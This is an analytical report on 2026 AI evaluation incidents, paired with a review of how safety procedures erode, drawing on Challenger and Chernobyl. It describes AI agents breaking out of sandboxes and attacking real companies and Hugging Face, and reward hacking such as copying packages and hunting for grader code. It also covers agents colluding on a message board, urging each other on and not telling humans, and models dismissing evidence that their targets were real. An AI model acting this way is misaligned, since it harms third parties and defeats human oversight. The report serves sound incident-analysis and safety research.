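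OpenAI's arrangements are less independent than those of a rocket range. It has not said who made the final decision on 27 June, when the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue. Under the new rule, the research, safety and security teams all receive the alert. The researchers know what the test is supposed to do and can recognise a harmless alert quickly, but they are also waiting for the results. There is a similar conflict with OpenAI's long-running model. Its monitor can pause a session, but the employee who wants the work finished then decides whether the model may continue.

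OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more independent oversight of larger decisions. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These reviews are too slow for an alert at night, but a similar group could approve restarting a stopped test, which is rarely as urgent.

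A site can keep the researchers' knowledge without giving them control by using different rules for stopping and restarting. Any team that receives an alert should be able to pause a run without the others' agreement. A restart after a serious alert should need approval from someone who does not depend on the results and has seen all earlier warnings about the same system. On 7 July, that person could have considered the May sighting and the responders' findings of 27 June alongside the news that the download service was working again.

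## Whether the site or the model failed

OpenAI treated the trouble mainly as a software fault when it repaired its download service in early July and restarted its cyber tests. If the agents' own conduct was the larger problem, the repair left most of it unfixed. Developers and outside experts have disagreed about whether the site or the model was more at fault in each of the large incidents of 2026, and Anthropic has changed its mind about its own.

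### Two diagnoses of one event

An operational failure is a mistake in how people set up or ran the test site, such as leaving a connection open or giving the model a task it could not complete. In an alignment failure, the model did something despite having enough information to determine that it should not. Investigators can find an operational failure in the site's settings and logs, but to find an alignment failure, they have to work out what information the model had and whether more would have changed what it did.

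The site and the model can both fail in the same incident, and the harm often required both failures, so proving one doesn't rule out the other. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package from a test machine that someone had left connected to the internet. The model could not have reached the package registry if the connection had been closed, and it would have done no harm if it had stopped at the first clear signs that it was on the real internet.

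### The case for an operational failure

A cyber test instructs a model to attack, so if the test machine is connected to the internet, some of the attacks will probably reach real systems. Many security practitioners see no need for a deeper explanation. Matthew Mittelsteadt blamed missing basic controls at Irregular, and Simon Willison was not surprised that agents without a network sandbox attacked real targets.

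News coverage sometimes obscured this point. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their environment, although the path at Irregular was open. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was troubled by what OpenAI's models could do, but pointed out that this was an exercise and that the released system would have guardrails. The guardrails should reassure customers more than staff at test sites, who often switch them off.

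Anthropic made the fullest version of the argument on 30 July, when it called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompt had told the models they had no internet access. Cyber exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target was not clear evidence that the models had left the simulation. The models used basic techniques, kept working on the assigned task and did not deliberately try to escape. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised a real company.

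Details that Anthropic published later strengthen the case that the site failed. The research model searched for other targets because the environment had automatically shut down its assigned one after 24 hours. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its broken task, but the exit it was given was faulty.

To test the effect of a working exit, Anthropic also replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was not working. This is probably the best evidence for the operational view, since a few lines of text and a working command would have prevented the attack.

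Even in July, Anthropic had reservations about Mythos 5. The model had needed an email address to register with the package registry and a phone number to get the address, and it had tried to find money to pay for the number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

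### Why Anthropic changed its view

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. Its September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where it will risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

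The main new evidence came from replays, in which researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, changed something in it and let the model continue. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have prevented it.

Signs that the registry was real mostly didn't change whether Mythos 5 acted outside the sandbox. Researchers added these signs to replays just before the model committed itself to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the registry might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

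When Mythos 5 was told explicitly that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. So evidence that the computer was real did change the model's behavior, but the model needed far more proof than a careful person would.

The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it had no stake in the answer. Anthropic showed each result from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described its evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But the original ignored it in only 27% of cases.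 In 72%, it described the result as part of the simulation.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge the risk as the run went on. When researchers paused the transcript shortly after the model had chosen its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero, although the evidence had grown. The model admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that no operator would read (27% against 13%).

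This doesn't show that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that read a model's internal activity detected a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated. However, these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

The other models had different problems:

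| Model | What it said about its target | What researchers found in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Only unambiguous evidence that the target was real stopped the planned upload |
| Internal research model | It was simulated, and later real | It usually carried on, but gave up if it had a proper exit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | Telling it that it lacked permission stopped it |
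| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It was part of the exercise | Anthropic did not replay this run |

The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was partly luck. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and assumed the organisers had arranged the company's participation. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing the business was years old made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had enough information to ask about permission and hardly ever did, so Anthropic can fairly call the model's behaviour reckless. But a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented it.

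Such a statement may not keep working for long. When researchers reminded Mythos 5, just before a harmful step, to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. These runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction at the beginning could be many actions back by the time it mattered.

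In a replay, the model inherits a history of bad decisions and may continue in the same direction. Replays are therefore better for learning what could have stopped a particular incident than for estimating how often a model would start one.

### Simulated replications and their limits

To estimate how often a model would start an incident, Anthropic built new scenarios and ran its models through them from the beginning. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived someone or broke into a third party's system. Another set consisted of ordinary software tasks that the model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox.

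| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All the models faced the same kind of impossible task but behaved very differently, which is hard to explain if the setup alone was at fault. Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst in the capture-the-flag scenario.

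The results don't show steady improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag task but slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Other AI models graded much of the output, and researchers could check only some of it.

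A deeper difficulty is that the models were right to think they were in a simulation. In every severely harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided the people were bots or actors.

Mythos 5 said that it was in a simulation even when it was attacking real systems, so its saying so is poor evidence that an action is safe. In UK AISI's simulations, it had also attacked when it could say that real people would suffer. Both findings count against a possible defense of the models, that they behave badly only when nobody can get hurt. The replications give good reason to distrust Mythos 5 at a test site, but much weaker grounds for predicting how often any model will cause harm outside one.

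### Unsolvable tasks and reward hacking at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident is harder to describe as a simple setup error, because its agents had to find unknown software flaws to get out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents attacked outside services to solve their evaluation tasks. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals.

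Some of the cheating had begun in training. During one training run that contributed to the research prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In another case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface that let it copy the original package. It briefly considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the package and received a high reward.

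Unsolvable tasks gave such agents a reason to cheat. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so the agents discussed at most about 16 of the other 700.

Impossibility may not explain all of that difference. An agent with a hard task also runs longer, so it has more time to find the board than an agent that finishes an easy task and stops.

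METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had previously earned credit on dozens of tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, presumably by some other route. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted such answers, since it checked only the flag.

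The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent with an impossible task could therefore obey and fail, or cheat and try to hide it. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject it. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and that this was the main motive for about 60.

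OpenAI made two operational mistakes by setting impossible tasks and offering the agents no safe way to stop. Neither mistake required the agents to attack another company, and they understood that their instructions ruled out the shortcut.

### What the agents knew, and whom they told

METR and a colleague from Redwood Research found strong evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

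Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models in Anthropic's incidents usually maintained that their targets were simulated or permitted. A false statement in the prompt can't excuse OpenAI's agents in the same way.

In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to notify. They didn't look for another way, and some reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were in charge.

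The missing reporting route was partly the site's fault. An employee who discovers a security breach normally knows whom to call, but these agents had no obvious way to report one. Providing a route would take little effort, though METR's findings don't suggest that many agents would have used it.

Some agents held back. METR describes one that saw malicious activity and decided to stay out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and left the board. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed, though the wider attack went on. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

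More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. This rate doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that used the board. The attackers were less than a tenth of all the agents launched, but most of the others may never have found the board, so nobody knows how many would have refused.

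METR's evidence has another weakness. The AI agents that did much of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, which may have made their reasoning look better than it was.

The agents' sacrifices for each other complicate the reward-hacking explanation. Some risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the grader worked. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others gave up a good deal of remaining computing budget under pressure. In November, Redwood Research reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their scores. That explanation fits the beginning of the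 incident better than it fits an agent giving up its own run for the group.

### What training on flawed tasks can do

Anthropic directly tested whether a habit of cheating can lead to something worse. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments with exploitable flaws. Models had cheated in some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be cheated.

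The resulting model pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tried, including Mythos 5, attacked in any run.

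Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI followed this up in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, using code and models that others can inspect. They found some of the effect, though with fairly wide error bars.

The 80-environment experiment suggests that enough reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out a long attack, but it doesn't show that this caused any particular incident. Anthropic deliberately chose flawed environments for the experiment, whereas a normal training run mixes them with many sound ones. The flawed share can still be substantial. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as cheating, broken tasks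 or misconfiguration.

The experiment fits OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's worst one. Mythos 5 never attacked in the simplified Hugging Face scenario, but it did severe harm in 82% of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic looked for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. Models may learn in training that most websites they see are fake, and then assume the same when unsure.

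Anthropic found that one of its decisions probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic's staff found that version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

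### What each diagnosis means for a test site

After an operational failure, a site should correct its configuration by checking the network, making sure that each task has a solution and giving the model a way to give up. It should also word its prompts carefully. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong. A model that is told it has no access but finds a working connection may infer that the internet itself is fake.

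These corrections take little work, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Its September assessment still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause". A site that blamed everything on the model could easily neglect these corrections.

After an alignment failure, a site should treat the model under test as a possible adversary, even if no one believes it is malicious. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. But a model that keeps looking for a way to finish an impossible task will test a sandbox much as an attacker would. The site therefore can't rely on the model's claim that a target is simulated, or on a prompt to restrain it for hours. It also needs to reconsider its barriers for each new model, since models can behave very differently on the same task.

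OpenAI's experience is the strongest reason to make this assumption for long, difficult cyber tests. Its agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so fixing known flaws could not have been enough.

The diagnosis also affects whom a developer needs to warn. Anthropic identified its Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, and the next day agents running on the same model began acting out of scope at UK AISI. If only the environment was at fault, Irregular and the affected organisations were the obvious ones to tell. If the model was also at fault, every other site running Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards needed to know at once, because the model could behave the same way there.

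## How safety procedures erode gradually

An operational failure may begin on the day of the test or years earlier. Giving agents open internet access was probably reasonable when UK AISI first did it, but it became dangerous as the models improved. Researchers have studied this kind of gradual decline in safety since the 1980s, mostly in spaceflight, shipping, the military and nuclear power.

### What counts as erosion

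A safety procedure erodes when it gradually weakens without anyone openly deciding to abandon it. Staff may grant exceptions until they become routine, rely on an outdated judgement, or stop doing a check properly. An investigator who suspects erosion has to rule out several other explanations.

An investigator can rule out a single mistake by looking at how staff handled earlier runs. If they skipped a check once after doing it properly on fifty runs, they made a mistake, but if they had been skipping it for months, the procedure had eroded.

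In an open trade-off, someone with the authority to decide knows about the risk and accepts it. OpenAI made one when it put its monitors on the work it considered riskiest and left out its cyber tests. A bad trade-off is not necessarily erosion, but a trade-off can become erosion if the reasons for it stop being true and nobody reviews it.

Whether an event was unforeseeable depends on what people at the site could have known beforehand. If the site's own logs or another site's published account contained a warning, that kind of event was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the details.

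The protection may also never have existed. A procedure can erode only if it once worked, so an investigator who finds no monitor has to check whether there ever was one.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The best-known theory of how safety procedures erode comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Its booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, writes that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned in the hours before launch that cold weather put the seals at risk.

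Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, a second ring stopped the gas each time, and NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the records of the case were extensive enough to show how an organisation's culture affects its decisions.

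Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the shuttle engineers did not see a pattern of danger. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the damage had happened in unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

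The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, and NASA took this as evidence that it was safe. The evidence was weak, because after 24 successes the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of losing a shuttle is still about 12% per flight.

Vaughan describes two conditions that kept the process going. The first is a culture of production, in which deadlines and budgets influence technical decisions. NASA still grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the schedule left no time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

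The second is structural secrecy, where an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is. NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, in open and adversarial meetings. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so each review confirmed the judgement made at the level below. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, refers to a tendency toward secrecy within separate parts of NASA. In her own chapter, Vaughan rejects the idea that individuals hid bad news, because everyone at the agency knew about the damaged seals.

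The people involved were also following the rules, and the waivers were official. Chicago Reference's publisher page for *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct. An auditor looking for broken rules could therefore have missed the problem.

In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept it. NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. The official investigation found the same organisational causes in both accidents. Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff, so its agreement with her is not fully independent support for the theory.

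### Drift under pressure to save money and effort

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gives a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload people can't bear, and the point beyond which an accident may happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both push the work towards the third boundary.

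Extra layers of protection can make this erosion harder to notice. If one of four safeguards fails, nothing visible happens to warn the people who rely on them. Each safeguard can weaken unnoticed until an ordinary variation in somebody's work causes an accident.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, loads, timetable and docking. Each decision made sense on its own, but none of these people could see how the decisions combined.

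Under this theory, two common remedies are unlikely to have a lasting effect. If a site adds a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counteracts the erosion only while it lasts. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

The army officer Scott Snook developed a related theory, practical drift, to explain a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Princeton University Press, the publisher of his book *Friendly Fire*, defines it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adapts the rules to its own daily work, which causes no trouble while the groups work apart. When they suddenly have to coordinate, each expects the others to follow the written rules.

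### Accidents without erosion

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents happen without any decline in safety procedures. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that serious accidents were bound to happen in systems with both properties, however carefully people ran them. Extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding complexity.

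A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency.

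The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow also expected these accidents to be rare, so a long safe record does not refute the theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked instead at near misses with American nuclear weapons and found enough of them to favour Perrow.

The theories overlap, but each makes a prediction that helps to distinguish it:

| Theory | What an investigator should find |
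|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Staff recorded the warning signs and formally accepted them, citing earlier successes |
| Drift towards the boundary (Rasmussen) | Several protections weakened wherever this saved money or effort, including recently added ones |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Each team's habits worked locally, and the failure came where one team expected another to follow the written rules |
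| Normal accidents (Perrow) | No procedure had weakened, and a safeguard may have contributed to the accident |
| High-reliability organisations (La Porte, Roberts) | Sites with similar hazards have different records, depending on how they train and check |

### The Chernobyl safety test

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. The plant's designers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the reactor's water pumps running for a short time. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992, INSAG-7) includes a Soviet commission's detailed history of the test. Tests on the neighbouring reactor in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough. Reactor 4 went into service in December 1983 without the test, and staff ran further tests in 1984 and 1985.

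The 1986 plan, like the previous two, called for staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and they did so at 14:00 on 25 April. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor went on running at about half power. The cooling system stayed disconnected for about 11 hours. The plant's chief engineer had authorised the disconnection for the test, but the test did not require so long without emergency cooling. The IAEA thinks this did not affect the accident, but calls it a sign that the plant lacked a safety culture.

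Staff began reducing the power again at 23:10. At 00:28 it fell unexpectedly to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200, although the plan called for 700. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead. By then they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction, and the reactor was highly unstable.

The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods back in. Each rod had a graphite section below its neutron-absorbing part. As a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite displaced water that had also been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the reactor briefly sped up. Alarms for a rapid rise in power went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. The IAEA considers the rods' effect to have probably been a decisive cause of the accident.

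In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the plant's operators, and the IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this in its first report. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of that account, the reactor's design faults could have led to disaster only if the operators flagrantly violated safety rules.

By 1992 the advisory group had learned that several of these actions had not broken any rules. Nothing prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts. Staff had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling, and at low power they were supposed to block an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines.

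The operators did break the rule that the equivalent of at least 15 control rods had to remain in the reactor. A calculation after the accident gave 8. But they had no direct display of this number. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Their instructions also did not explain that an emergency shutdown depended on the number of rods in the reactor.

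Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes to the design, but made none. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The second report therefore moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It still criticised the operators, most severely for changing the test without approval. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International objected that the report relied on a false assumption about the cooling water's temperature, which the critic had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

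Gradual erosion explains only part of what went wrong at Chernobyl. Attention to the warning from Ignalina faded without anyone deciding to ignore it, and disconnecting the emergency cooling had become a normal step in the test plans. But the decision to continue at 200 megawatts was not gradual, since staff made it in a single night. The rules had also been weak from the start, because they treated the test as electrical work and did not require approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator.

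The IAEA refers to pressure to meet production goals at Chernobyl, where the test was delayed because the grid needed electricity. Rasmussen lists Chernobyl among accidents that resulted from cost pressure in a competitive environment, but a Soviet power station had no commercial competitors, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

Anthropic has described a similar decline in its own vetting of training environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. These are not evaluation sites, but vetting them is a safety procedure because a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat.

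The procedure had worked in at least one case, in February 2026. During training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier version of the model.

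By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to make the final decision on each one flagged. Cheating and configuration errors began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

A growing backlog can lower the standard of review without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers have time to examine 80 properly. After ten weeks, 200 flags are waiting. The company can delay training, use environments that nobody has reviewed, or ask reviewers to work faster. Reviewers would have to spend a fifth less time on each flag to keep up with 100 a week.

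In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The company has not said when this happened, how often, or why. Rasmussen's theory fits best if reviewers were short of time, while Vaughan's seems closer if they had seen so many false alarms that they no longer expected a real one. Records of how long reviewers spent on each flag could help distinguish these explanations.

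Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the accidental training to several configuration errors and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

Anthropic responded by freezing changes to the environments in April. Its teams rebuilt the review process and wrote a common specification for environments and rewards. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

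During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. These had several kinds of faults, so the figure does not measure how many had taught a model something harmful. But earlier checks had either missed the faults or not led to their repair.

This case fits the definition of erosion well, because a procedure that had worked became inadequate as the workload grew, and Anthropic did not decide to weaken it. Unlike NASA, Anthropic noticed the decline without a public disaster. But the repair was limited to training. One Claude model had already broken into an outside system in January, and the tests at Irregular continued with an open connection that nobody had checked.

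### Where erosion fits the incidents of 2026

UK AISI's incident is the clearest case of erosion, because the institute kept relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models.

The tests at Irregular are a weaker example of gradual erosion. Neither Irregular nor its clients have shown that anyone used to test the connection, so there may never have been a check to erode. Irregular says it normally checks fictional company names against real ones, so the failure of that check could be either erosion or a single mistake.

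Taken alone, OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the tests continue looks like a misjudgement. Together with the sighting in May and the restart in July, it resembles the normalization of deviance, although these events spanned only six weeks, while NASA accepted damaged seals for years. The agents' escape through unknown software flaws is closer to what Perrow called a normal accident.

### Finding erosion before an accident

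Critics can object that people diagnose drift only after an accident. Rasmussen admits that workers rarely follow rules to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike by doing so. An investigator who looks for departures from procedure will therefore find some at any site, even a safe one. Vaughan adds that hindsight draws attention to the changes that failed, while accidents that other changes prevented go unnoticed.

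The objection is largely right about the classic cases. Vaughan and Snook each began with a disaster and worked backwards, and Rasmussen relied heavily on accident reports. To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would also need to study organisations that had drifted just as far without an accident.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen predicted. This shows that the theory is precise enough to make predictions, but not that real organisations behave the same way.

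Anthropic's freeze is better evidence that people can find erosion early. NASA tried something similar after Columbia, setting up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring faults that engineers had already judged safe, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Vaughan doubted that the centre would have enough influence to overturn judgements the agency had accepted for years.

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argues that organisations under competitive pressure need visible indicators of where safe operation ends. An AI test site could measure several:

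| What to measure | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|
| Number of model generations since anyone reviewed a permission | The permission is older than the model now using it |
| Exceptions to a safety rule | Staff keep renewing them without new evidence |
| Length of the review queue and time spent on each item | The queue grows while the time per item falls |
| Dismissed alerts that a second reviewer considers correct | The share rises |
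| Hours that a protection is off, compared with hours of testing | The protection stays off between tests |

The second review of dismissed alerts would not take much work. Suppose a site picks 50 dismissed alerts at random and gives them to someone who does not know the first reviewer's decision. If 5 turn out to have been wrongly dismissed, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

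Some of these measures are ambiguous. For example, recorded exceptions may rise because staff have become more careless or because they have started to report honestly. A site should decide in advance what result will make it stop and investigate. Otherwise, staff can explain away each bad result, as NASA's engineers did with each damaged seal.

Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict accidents at AI test sites. Checking the age of permissions would probably have drawn attention to UK AISI's internet access before July, but none of the five measures would have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's download service.

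## Time, money and access: the pressures on testers

Rasmussen's theory predicts that protections weaken wherever relaxing them saves money or effort. People who test AI models for danger complain of too little time, expensive tests and poor access to the models, and any of these could weaken a safety procedure. There is good evidence that these pressures exist, but much less that they have made a test site unsafe. Most of the evidence comes from testers describing their working conditions, and the published accounts seldom identify a skipped check.

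### Short windows before release

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises a *Financial Times* story from April 2025, which reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025) adds that the story came from eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with the reasoning model o3, and one person testing it called the change "reckless".

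Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had done the work in a relatively short time with simple scaffolding, and that more elicitation effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR's statement is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because its source is named.

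The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss, because its testers were still working out how to test such a model, and later teams could reuse their methods. But a few days is too short for the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4.

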